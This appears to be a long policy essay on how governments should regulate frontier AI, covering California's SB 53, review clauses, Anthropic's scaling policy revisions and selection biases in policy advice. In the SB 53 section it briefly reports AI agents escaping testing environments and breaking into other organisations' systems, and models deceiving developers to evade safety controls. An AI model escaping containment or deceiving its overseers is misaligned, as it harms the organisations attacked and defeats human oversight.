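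The reply about burdens is convincing for the largest companies, but it doesn't apply to smaller developers that have made no such commitments. The reply about heavier regulation depends on compulsory reports being more trustworthy than voluntary ones. Developers would write most of these reports, so they could still disclose selectively unless outsiders can check the contents. The distinction between process and substance is also not firm enough to support the argument. For example, a process rule that requires an independent audit before a model's release becomes a ban if no auditor is available.

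### The California Report and its historical cases

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a study of how California should govern AI. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that governments should count forecasts, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harms that have already occurred. Nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive damage. They also argued, based on the history of other industries, that the opportunity to set good rules for AI may not last indefinitely.

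Bommasani, Singer and colleagues base their case for acting early mainly on the history of the internet. Engineers designed its first protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another, and the design stayed in place despite repeated warnings about security. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that compromised 5 to 10% of all connected machines within a day. He was convicted, but the weaknesses remained. Bommasani and colleagues infer that early choices persist and that the United States missed its opportunity to build in security. They cite consumer losses of 0.9 to 4.1% of GDP a year, but don't estimate how much an earlier fix would have prevented.

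The internet's early design choices persisted, but a bad early rule might have persisted too. Those choices were also engineering decisions within a government project, which are only loosely comparable to legislation for a private industry. A more secure design might have slowed the internet's growth, though nobody knows by how much.

The history of tobacco is a good argument for requiring companies to open their private research on risks to outside scrutiny, because tobacco companies knew of the harm and publicly emphasised doubt. But researchers had published robust evidence linking smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the first federal rule came only in 1966. The case therefore supports acting on strong evidence that an industry disputes, rather than acting before the evidence exists.

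The tobacco case also suggests a risk in process regulation, since a poor disclosure rule can get in the way of a better one. The 1966 disclosure rule required a one-line warning on cigarette packets. The companies had lobbied for that line instead of something stronger, and the weaker federal regulation overrode more assertive measures in the states.

Energy companies modelled global warming accurately between the 1960s and the 1980s, while telling the public that the science was uncertain. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues infer that simulations deserve weight before damage is visible, and that independent assessment could have helped policymakers act. But climate simulations rest on well-understood physics, and forecasts of AI systems escaping human control have no comparable foundation. According to the same report, academic projections agreed with the companies' internal ones. Policymakers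 presumably had access to the academic projections and still did little, so a lack of independent forecasts cannot have been the main obstacle.

The report also briefly describes regulations that worked, including pesticide rules, building codes and seat belt requirements. According to a federal estimate, seat belts have saved more than 8,900 lives a year over the past four decades. But the seat belt requirement is not an example of regulating ahead of the evidence, because the federal government imposed it on new cars only in 1968, nine years after Volvo introduced the modern belt and after a long period of fact-finding.

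Bommasani, Singer and colleagues caution that AI companies may not share the motives of tobacco and oil companies. A bigger problem is that, in choosing cases, they looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. In all three long cases governments did too little, and they include no early rules that did harm. The cases therefore show that delay can do great harm without establishing how often early action turns out better than waiting.

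### What disclosure costs, and what urgency can hide

Casper and colleagues call the downside of registering advanced models "practically negligible", because the worst outcome is some unintended paperwork. They are comparing the paperwork with the full list of large-scale risks from AI. They should compare it only with the part of those risks that registration would remove, which may be small.

The California Report gives a fuller account of the costs. It cites an estimate that the American cybersecurity agency would spend billions of dollars over ten years administering mandatory incident reports, but projects far greater benefits. Compliance can be poor even when reporting is compulsory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. If the definition of an incident is too broad, trivial reports hide important ones, so the California Report recommends that governments start with a narrow set of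 harms and revise it regularly. It also discusses "transparency washing", in which disclosure replaces real improvement. To counter this, it recommends publishing the information and planning in advance how to use it.

Advisers can also use urgency to excuse weak analysis. *Radical Optionality*, an essay in favour of early reporting and transparency rules, starts from the possibility that AI will change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It concludes that virtually anything governments can do to improve the odds, even marginally, is worth the cost. That may be true of measures that do improve the odds, but an adviser still has to find out which ones do. If the stakes are *S* and a policy changes the probability of a good outcome by *d*, its value is *d* × *S*. Higher stakes increase both the benefit of a helpful policy and the damage from a harmful one, but knowing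 *S* doesn't help an adviser tell whether *d* is positive.

### The first disclosure laws

Wiener used the California Report to expand a new bill, SB 53, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and its main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Anthropic supported the law and noted that it relies on disclosure instead of prescribing technical measures. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that New York and Illinois had also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting by October 2026.

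National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out the duties under SB 53. Developers of the most compute-intensive models must publish transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models. A violation can cost them up to $1 million.

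Jason Winshell reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry. Late amendments also narrowed eligibility for its whistleblower protections, according to his *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

California's SB 53 faced its first serious test in the summer of 2026, when the companies involved disclosed that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their testing environments and broken into other organisations' systems. According to Jefferson Public Radio, the law mostly limits reportable incidents to those involving death, injury or an actual catastrophe, and advocates of regulation wanted a lower threshold that would cover more incidents like these. The law also counts cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls,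 so some of the break-ins may have qualified. Even so, the law was meant to bring evidence to light, and its definition of a reportable incident apparently excluded much of the year's most important evidence.

Bommasani, Singer and colleagues had advised governments to start with a narrow definition and then revise it. Pressure to revise it built up quickly. OpenAI, which had opposed Californian regulation in 2024, asked the same summer for stronger monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed among California's unfinished tasks getting the government enough information about serious incidents. Scott Singer was also a lead writer of the California Report, so this is a friendly assessment.

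On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a panel of four experts. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the panel wants companies to report more kinds of incident, and to report critical ones within 48 hours. It also wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had told legislators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. California had passed two laws on auditors earlier in the year, but neither requires a company to use an auditor. Legislators could not propose new bills until 7 December, so the original reporting rule was still in force.

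According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the panel went well beyond disclosure, proposing that the state set baseline safety standards, order emergency shutdowns, and gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. Opponents of disclosure rules had feared this kind of move towards substantive regulation. But as far as the public record shows, the break-ins prompted it, not the reports that companies had filed under SB 53. Alondra Nelson, one of the four experts, was also one of the seventeen researchers who had demanded strong evidence in 2024, so at least in her case the demand was not a pretext for never acting.

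The panel recommended only standby authority to impose a cap if automated AI research creates a material risk of catastrophe. The campaign AI Special Session wants the cap immediately, arguing that by the time the danger is clear it may be too late. This applies the argument against delay to a substantive rule, and for such rules Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell accept that ignorance can be a reason to wait. The campaigners may be right about the danger, but they also need to show that a cap in one state would reduce it and not just move the research elsewhere.

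## The case for acting now with rules that can be undone

California's proposed standby power to cap AI research would have no effect until a stated danger appeared. People who favour such designs think governments have options between acting and waiting. A government can adopt a rule now that specifies when it ends, who may change it, or what has to happen before it applies.

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, propose a strategy along these lines in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to hold off on strict AI regulation for now but build the ability to regulate it, for example by hiring technical experts, testing models and writing rules that an agency can adjust. Building that ability takes years, so they expect that a government that waits until a danger is obvious will regulate badly or too late. They don't claim to know how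 AI will develop, so, like Flynn in 2017, they look for measures that would help in almost any future.

### Expiry dates and supervised trials

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This shifts the burden of assembling a majority from the people who want to repeal the law to the people who want to keep it. The clause achieves little if legislators renew the law without looking at the evidence, which is likely when the renewal is one item in a large bill. It does harm if a good law lapses because the legislature is deadlocked.

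The US Congress put an expiry date on sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001. The deadline prompted a debate, and Congress held hearings and added some safeguards before making fourteen of the powers permanent in 2006. One law cannot show how often temporary powers become permanent.

How long a temporary rule lasts also matters. In June 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, until the Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The ban would have expired on its own, but Winter and Bullock still objected that it would close off options. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so nobody could rely on it to lift the ban early or replace state laws with federal rules. Winter and Bullock also consider it a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years, in which case the ban might have lasted through the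 period when state laws mattered most.

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which an agency lets a few firms test a product under relaxed rules, usually with a time limit and a cap on the number of customers. A financial regulator might let a lender use an AI system to decide 500 loan applications, then use the results to judge whether to change the general rule. A trial of that size will almost certainly miss a harm that affects one customer in 100,000. Firms also choose whether to take part, and careless ones may prefer not to have a regulator watching.

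Drug regulators have the same difficulty with small trials. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) point out in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* that clinical trials follow relatively small groups of fairly healthy adults, and an approved drug then reaches far more people, who differ much more from one another. A sandbox is also limited for the most advanced AI models, because an agency can only relax rules that already exist.

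### Thirty-two American attempts at revision

McCray and colleagues investigated how often American regulators update their rules as knowledge improves. They used the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that committed in advance to re-evaluating a policy from scratch and systematically gathered new evidence for the re-evaluation. They collected 32 federal initiatives, partly from a 1996 report to the American Bar Association and partly by asking lawyers and officials for more. Only five met both conditions.

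McCray and colleagues excluded more than half of the 32 programmes at the first check, either because they could not confirm that anybody had carried the programme out or because it had not changed the substance of any rule. Six of those excluded were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Some of the remaining programmes changed rules without gathering new evidence, while others gathered evidence but did not change any rules. The federal road safety agency published studies on the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule it had revised as a result.

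General orders from the White House did no better. Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all told agencies to review their existing rules, but only Bush's order left a public record of the results. Even in that case, a senior Republican adviser on regulation had difficulty identifying specific changes.

The five programmes that qualified covered air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal feed. In 1977 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to re-examine its national air quality standards every five years. Agency staff summarise the research on a pollutant, and outside scientists check the summary before policy officials consider changing the limit. The EPA fell behind schedule and began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. It eventually reviewed the standards for all six pollutants,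 tightening some and relaxing others.

The reviews also changed what the EPA measured. It first measured the total amount of particles in the air, which mostly reflected visible smoke. When studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, it switched to particles under 10 micrometres across, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. Congress paid for ten years of research to inform the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues think encouraging such research is a major advantage of planned adaptation, because funders have little reason to pay for research on a decision nobody intends to reopen.

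Less money was available for the nutrition standards. A panel of scientists used to update the recommended daily allowances of vitamins and other nutrients about every five years. The National Institutes of Health provided core funding until 1995, but since then the panel has had to find sponsors for each review.

The figure of five out of 32 doesn't measure how often scheduled reviews succeed, because the sample was informal and mixed presidential orders covering the whole government with small programmes at single agencies. McCray and colleagues were also looking for successes and may have missed some. Their survey is much better evidence that a promise to review a rule often has no effect. An adviser who recommends a review clause should also say who will pay for the evidence and who can go to court if the review doesn't happen.

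Interest in planned adaptation has since spread to newer technologies. Oye and Petersen helped plan a 2016 conference on it. According to IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), the sessions covered self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

### Definitions that an agency can update

A five-year review is too slow for a definition that may be out of date within months. Winter and Bullock cite SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, which would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025, a few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of the underlying system apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have had to pass another law to lower the bill's threshold, whereas an agency could have changed a regulation much faster.

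Winter and Bullock probably overstate the case when they call the threshold "more or less obsolete" by then. The largest American developers would presumably still have exceeded $100 million, and DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run. But the bill would not have covered a model of roughly the kind it was written for.

They also point to the European Union's AI Act, which lets regulators update many details but fixes some basic definitions in law. The act attaches certain duties to models rather than to the companies that make them. When a company modifies an existing model, it is often unclear whether the result is a new model with its own duties or a new version of the old one. Regulators cannot solve this by changing a number, because legislators chose the model as the unit to regulate.

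Legislators sometimes have good reasons to make a definition hard to change. Earlier drafts of SB 1047 had a definition that was easier to update, and Winter and Bullock think the sponsors probably added the cost threshold to reassure start-ups that the law would never apply to them. An agency that can lower a threshold to cover a cheap, dangerous model can also lower it to cover a harmless one, or raise it until it covers no company. Winter and Bullock would limit the agency's powers and have elected politicians supervise it. They accept that voters would still have less control over the rules than if the legislature had written them.

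### Anthropic's promise to pause

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if a stated capability appears or a stated event occurs. Like Bommasani and colleagues' blueprint, it can win support from people who disagree about the risk. A well-known example is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, adopted in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy was the first of its kind and that eleven other companies have adopted similar ones.

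The policy defined AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model belonged at level 3 if, for example, access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic had to put a level's safeguards in place before it trained or released a model at that level. It promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

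To make the promise workable, Anthropic agreed to test its models every three months and each time their "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute measures training effort, counting better methods as well as more computation. Anthropic intended the tests to give warning well before a model became dangerous, with a sixfold safety margin, so that it could stop training in time. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

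Anthropic's board could change the policy after consulting a separate trust. The company wrote that it expected most changes to be incremental, but that it could imagine loosening the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state's AI project being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a submission on the British government's proposals, described the promise to pause as perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

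The policy did affect what Anthropic built. The company says it developed better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons to meet the level 3 standard, and it activated the level 3 safeguards in May 2025.

Anthropic also loosened the policy in small steps. According to the list of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the second version (October 2024) dropped the sixfold margin because the science of testing could not support a precise figure. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, to give staff time for more thorough tests. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before reaching the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated level 3, it decided that level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

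Williams and Freund found a more important change in a footnote to the second version. The footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. From October 2024, the promise to pause therefore depended on what competitors did. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

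Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It will keep its level 3 protections, report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and publish safety goals that it does not consider binding. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that all competitors that will soon have one have their risks under control and Anthropic does not. Most of the stronger protections against theft of its models are now only recommendations.

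One reason Anthropic (2026) gave for the change was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Slower studies in real laboratories gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but it could not use such uncertain evidence to persuade other companies or governments to act.

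Another reason was that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards by itself. For example, the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in before models reached the higher levels, but federal politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

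### Whether the promise was binding

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that people could easily get the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast". In the LessWrong discussion of the post, one critic reported hearing exactly that from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of the promise.

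The critics mainly argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. On their reading, Anthropic would pause only if its leaders still thought pausing was a good idea when the time came. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some no longer believe any AI company's safety promises.

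Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a first attempt at a new kind of policy to change radically. He had hoped that if-then commitments would lead to regulation, and he had suggested in earlier writing that companies have escape clauses in case their rivals refused to join in. This is a fair defence of his own record but a weaker one of Anthropic's, because Anthropic told readers of its 2023 policy to expect mostly incremental changes, and the only stated exception was for an extreme emergency.

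Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy at first but came to view it more favourably. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have tempted the company to understate the risk it was adding. Williams and Freund preferred what Anthropic did, which was to drop the promise openly and explain why. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could oblige it to pause.

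This is a good argument for changing the policy in 2026, but it also counts against the original promise. The risk that competitors would not pause was foreseeable in 2023, and the emergency exception already dealt with an extreme version of it. A promise that made sense only if others joined in should have included that condition from the start. The original wording was therefore premature, even if the general idea was sound.

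Anthropic handled parts of the revision well. It published its reasons, kept a list of changes and acted before a crisis forced it to. It had also learned how ambiguous its tests were and how little governments were willing to do. But little of this suggested that a dangerous model would be safer than Anthropic had thought in 2023. The promise seems to have been binding while compliance was manageable, and Anthropic withdrew it before compliance could become very burdensome. Three more versions followed by 26 May 2026, according to Anthropic's policy page.

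The case provides much less evidence about if-then rules in law. A company's board cannot rewrite a statute, and a statute would also apply to the company's competitors, at least those in the same jurisdiction. But legislators would still have to define a threshold that tests can detect, which Anthropic could not do reliably.

### Rules that opponents can remove

The main objection to reversible rules is that opponents can easily get rid of a rule that a government can easily loosen. Companies can afford to send lawyers and economists to every review, while the campaigners who won the rule may have moved on or run out of money. McCray and colleagues speculate that this is why public-interest groups rarely ask agencies to reopen rules, even ones they think are too weak. They also suggest that companies often prefer stability to a better rule, which would make attacks at each review less likely.

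A simple model makes the objection more precise. Suppose a rule is good with probability *p*. Keeping a good rule brings benefit *b*, and keeping a bad one does harm *c*. A review removes a bad rule with probability *r* and a good rule with probability *q*. Compared with making the rule permanent, the review gains (1 − *p*) × *r* × *c* on average by removing bad rules and loses *p* × *q* × *b* by removing good ones. If the rule is 60% likely to be good and *b* equals *c*, the review does more good than harm only if *r* is more than 1.5 times *q*. A review that merely follows the lobbying would probably fail this test, because companies lobby against costly rules whether the rules are good or bad.

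Supporters of reversible rules can reply that a well-designed review distinguishes good rules from bad ones. The EPA's reviews led to both stricter and looser limits, which would be unexpected if industry had simply captured them. In all five of the successful programmes that McCray and colleagues found, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from the people who decided whether to change the rule. After cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners in 1974, critics accused the aviation regulator and the White House of resisting the accident investigators' recommendations. Congress responded by making the investigators independent of the Transportation Department. The investigators have issued more than 10,000 safety recommendations, many of them since that change, and the authorities have carried out over 80%.

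Some people worry instead that a government with flexible powers will use them too readily. Because of this worry, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals and rely on elected politicians to restrain the agencies. That protects against an overeager regulator, but not against politicians who want to abolish a useful rule. A legislature could guard against both by requiring an independent assessment of the evidence before an agency tightens or loosens a rule.

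Anthropic's policy has little protection of this kind. Williams and Freund point out that the company sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress, decides what to leave out of its public reports, and has to bring in independent reviewers only under narrow conditions.

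## Why a brief analysis tends to favour the proposal

A review clause deals with a rule that somebody has already judged good enough to adopt. Advisers recommend the policies that look best, and a policy can look best because it is good or because somebody has overestimated it. Even if the errors in those first judgements are random, the recommended policies will therefore tend to be overestimated.

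### Picking the best of several rough estimates

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that a person who takes estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even when every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options, the average shortfall is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error. With thirty, it is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook that the forum user lukeprog quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

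The curse weakens when the options' true values differ, though less than Smith and Winkler first thought. In 2007 they corrected a simulation error that had understated the shortfall. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the corrected shortfall is 0.54, up from 0.22.

Their remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what one would have expected before doing the analysis. Let *V* be the estimate and *m* the prior mean, which is the average value of proposals of that kind. If true values have a standard deviation of *s* and the errors have a standard deviation of *e*, the corrected estimate is

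*w* × *V* + (1 − *w*) × *m*, where *w* = 1 / (1 + (*e*/*s*)²).

Suppose an adviser compares ten proposals whose true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that half of all such proposals do harm. Her study is brief, and her errors have a standard deviation of 2. The weight *w* is then 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. The best-looking of the ten has an estimated value of 3.4 on average but is really worth only about 0.7, and 23% of the time it is harmful. More careful study would change the picture a good deal:

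| Standard deviation of the errors | Weight on the estimate | Average estimate of the winner | Average true value of the winner | Chance that the winner is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 23% |

These figures assume that true values and errors both follow normal distributions, that the errors are independent of each other and of the true values, and that the adviser always picks the proposal with the highest estimate. As the analysis gets worse, the winning proposal's estimate rises on average while its true value falls. Recommending several proposals doesn't solve this. With errors of 2, the top three have an average estimate of 2.4 and an average true value of about 0.5.

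Still, the adviser in this example made a reasonable choice, because her winner is worth more on average than any of the other nine and more than doing nothing. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, makes the general point that the estimate is too optimistic but the decision is not necessarily wrong.

If the average proposal does harm, the decision to recommend the winner can itself be wrong. With a prior mean of −1 and everything else unchanged, the winner's estimated value is still positive, at 2.4, but its true value averages −0.3 and it is harmful more often than not. The choice of prior therefore matters, and one commenter under lukeprog's post objected that it isn't obvious which prior to use. Two people who disagree about whether most early rules for new technologies help or backfire will start with prior means on opposite sides of zero, so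 they could agree on every estimate in the study and still disagree about whether to recommend the winner.

The decision can also go wrong when an adviser has studied some proposals much more closely than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated a choice among thirty charities that were equally good on average, but the errors in the estimates were four times as large for half of them as for the rest. Picking the highest estimate meant choosing a poorly understood charity 93% of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. After shrinkage, the highest estimate belonged to a well-understood charity 90% of the time and was the right choice in about three-quarters of the runs. In policy, picking the highest unadjusted estimate favours new ideas over familiar ones. A licensing scheme that nobody has tried has a wider range of possible estimates than an extension of existing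 product safety law, so it is more likely to be ranked first by mistake.

Applying the formula requires values for *s* and *e*, which can come from a long record of estimates and outcomes. Large technology companies have such records because they run many experiments. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that a correction of this kind reduced bias in evaluations at Meta. The charity evaluator GiveWell relies partly on judgement. According to titotal, it multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, because the evidence that they raise incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. Advisers on AI law have less evidence to work from than GiveWell. They can be fairly sure that their best estimate is too high, but they can't say by how much.

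### When ten groups judge the same proposal

Selection also happens across advisers. Suppose ten groups study the same proposal, all wanting only the common good, and each recommends it if its own estimate of the net benefit is above zero. Whether anyone recommends the proposal depends on the highest of the ten estimates, not the average. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, called this the unilateralist's curse. It arises whenever any one member of a group can start something that affects everyone. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so earlier, but one person who saw little harm in it was enough.

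Let *V* be the true value of the proposal, and let *F* be the cumulative distribution of each group's error. If *V* is negative, a single group will judge the proposal to be good with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*), and at least one of *N* groups will do so with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For a proposal worth −1 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, *p* is 16%. With ten groups, there is an 82% chance that at least one favours the proposal, but about a 0.2% chance that a majority does.

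Groups that decide against an idea often publish nothing about it. If one group recommends a proposal and nine others consider and drop it, an official may see only the favourable report and have no way of knowing about the other nine. A legislature that consulted all ten before making the recommendation law would probably reject it.

A group can allow for this without talking to the others by asking what it would believe if its own estimate turned out to be the highest. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that, when true values and errors both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, each of two groups should act only on an estimate above 0.54. With four groups, the threshold rises to 1.

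The 82% figure depends on the groups making their mistakes independently, but groups that read the same papers and consult the same experts will share some mistakes. If half of the variance of each group's error is common to all ten, the chance that at least one favours the bad proposal falls to 54%. If they share the whole error, it falls to 16%, but whenever one group favours the proposal, all ten do, and an official sees unanimous expert support. Governments adopted the Wassenaar definition of intrusion software in roughly this way. None of the 41 blocked it, presumably because none had learned how security researchers would read it.

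*The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that conformity, loyalty and fear of punishment already do more than enough to stop people from acting against the prevailing view. The post lists people who did a great deal of good by defying it, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, who made doctors wash their hands. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical evidence may support this argument, and that the curse may even have done some good by offsetting excessive deference.

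How far that applies to policy advice depends on who gives it. An employee who wants to disclose her company's safety failures faces strong pressure to keep quiet. A think tank faces little such pressure and gets more attention for a new proposal than for a report that recommends nothing. Advisers on AI policy also get little feedback about their mistakes. 80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* suggests that AI policy may be the riskiest field the organisation recommends, partly because success is hard to measure.

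### How people respond to a rule

So far we have assumed that the individual estimates are unbiased. In practice, a brief study is likely to overestimate a proposal's value because it leaves out how people will respond.

Suppose a country requires a licence for training any AI model above a compute threshold. A developer might evade the rule by training a model just below the threshold, or it might move its training to another country. Its customers might switch to a foreign model that the rule doesn't cover, and foreign rivals might spend more because they see a chance to catch up. An analyst with two weeks can list the models above the threshold and the dangers they pose, but she can't observe these responses because they haven't happened yet. To predict them, she would need to know what it costs to move a training run abroad and how rival governments make decisions, which takes far longer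 to find out.

Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, compares this sort of problem to chess. Ideally, a player would work through every move and countermove to the end of the game. Since that is impossible, a chess program calculates perhaps a dozen moves and replies ahead, then scores the resulting position by rough signs of strength, such as how many pieces each side has. The stopping point matters a great deal, because a player who stops right after her own capture counts the piece she wins but not the one she loses on the next move.

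An analyst usually looks first at the effect a policy's designers intended, which is nearly always good, and a brief study tends to stop there. It then leaves out how people respond to the policy. The strongest responses usually come from the people the rule restrains, who have good reason to get around it. If a rule stops an activity that does harm *h*, but a share *r* of the activity moves somewhere else, where it does harm *k*, the benefit is *h* − *r* × *k*, before counting the cost of the rule. If half of the activity moves to a place where it does twice as much harm, the benefit is zero.

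Some responses to a policy make it better than it first looked. Other countries may copy the rule, or developers may find a cheap way to comply that also makes their products safer. So leaving out responses doesn't always make a proposal look better than it is, and nobody can tell from first principles how large the responses will be. Past reversals give some idea of how often responses matter.

People who share the adviser's aims also respond. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a first-year medical student who starts first aid on an injured pedestrian. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees that somebody has taken charge and doesn't call. The student's help looks useful but leaves the pedestrian worse off. A weak law can have this effect if legislators who would have passed a better one decide that the problem is already being dealt with.

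### Considerations that overturn the conclusion

A longer study might still miss the one fact or argument that matters most. Bostrom calls something a crucial consideration if taking it into account would overturn the conclusion about where to direct one's efforts. In his example, a hiker carefully adjusts her route by compass and works out how much water she can safely pour away. She then discovers that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which means her adjustments were worthless and more of them would not have helped.

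Several crucial considerations can point in opposite directions, in which case the verdict changes each time someone finds another. Bostrom's main example from technology policy, which draws partly on Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, is whether to fund nanotechnology:

- It could improve medicine, manufacturing and energy, so fund it.
- It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction, so don't.
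- Somebody will develop it anyway, and responsible people should get there first, so fund it.
- Responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave less time to prepare for the dangers, so don't.
- Nobody will prepare seriously until a big project begins, and a project that begins earlier takes longer and leaves more time, so fund it now.
- Superintelligent AI could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, but not the other way round, so it is better for AI to come first. Oppose the funding.
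- Opposing it would antagonise the scientists whose cooperation is needed on safeguards, so don't oppose it.

Bostrom saw no reason to think the list ended there. A person who stops at the fifth step has done far more analysis than one who stops at the first, but both recommend funding. Someone who stops at the fourth or sixth step recommends against it.

Further analysis does not always bring an answer closer to the truth, although people often expect it to, as further measurement would. It does when the considerations get smaller as the work goes on. If an analyst finds effects worth 8, −4, 2 and −1 in that order, her running total is 8, 4, 6 and 5, and the verdict never changes. But people tend to find the most obvious considerations first, and these need not be the largest. If the effects are 3, −5, 4 and −6, the running total is 3, −2, 2 and −4, and the verdict changes at every step.

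The bias comes from when people stop analysing, not from changes in the verdict themselves. Suppose that after each new consideration the verdict is equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, whatever it was before. An adviser who is looking for something to recommend stops at the first favourable verdict and gives up after three unfavourable ones. She will recommend the policy seven times out of eight, although the verdict after three considerations would be favourable only half the time. An adviser who is looking for reasons to reject the policy would make the opposite mistake.

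Bostrom expects many such reversals when people try to improve the very long-run future, where they have had almost no feedback, but few when they pursue ordinary goals such as health or a successful career, which billions have already pursued. He also doesn't weight the steps in his examples. Some steps in the nanotechnology example may be far weaker than others, and an analyst who estimated their sizes might find that the first two are enough to decide the verdict. The example shows that a verdict can keep changing, but not how often this happens in practice.

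### Working assumptions that become doctrine

Analysts who are short of time have to take some things for granted. *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* (Holland Michel, 2023), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, describes what happens when nobody checks those assumptions later. Holland Michel reviewed national AI strategies, bills and technical literature and found four common assumptions: that AI is intelligent, that more data makes better AI, that countries are in a race to develop it, and that engineers can build ethics into it.

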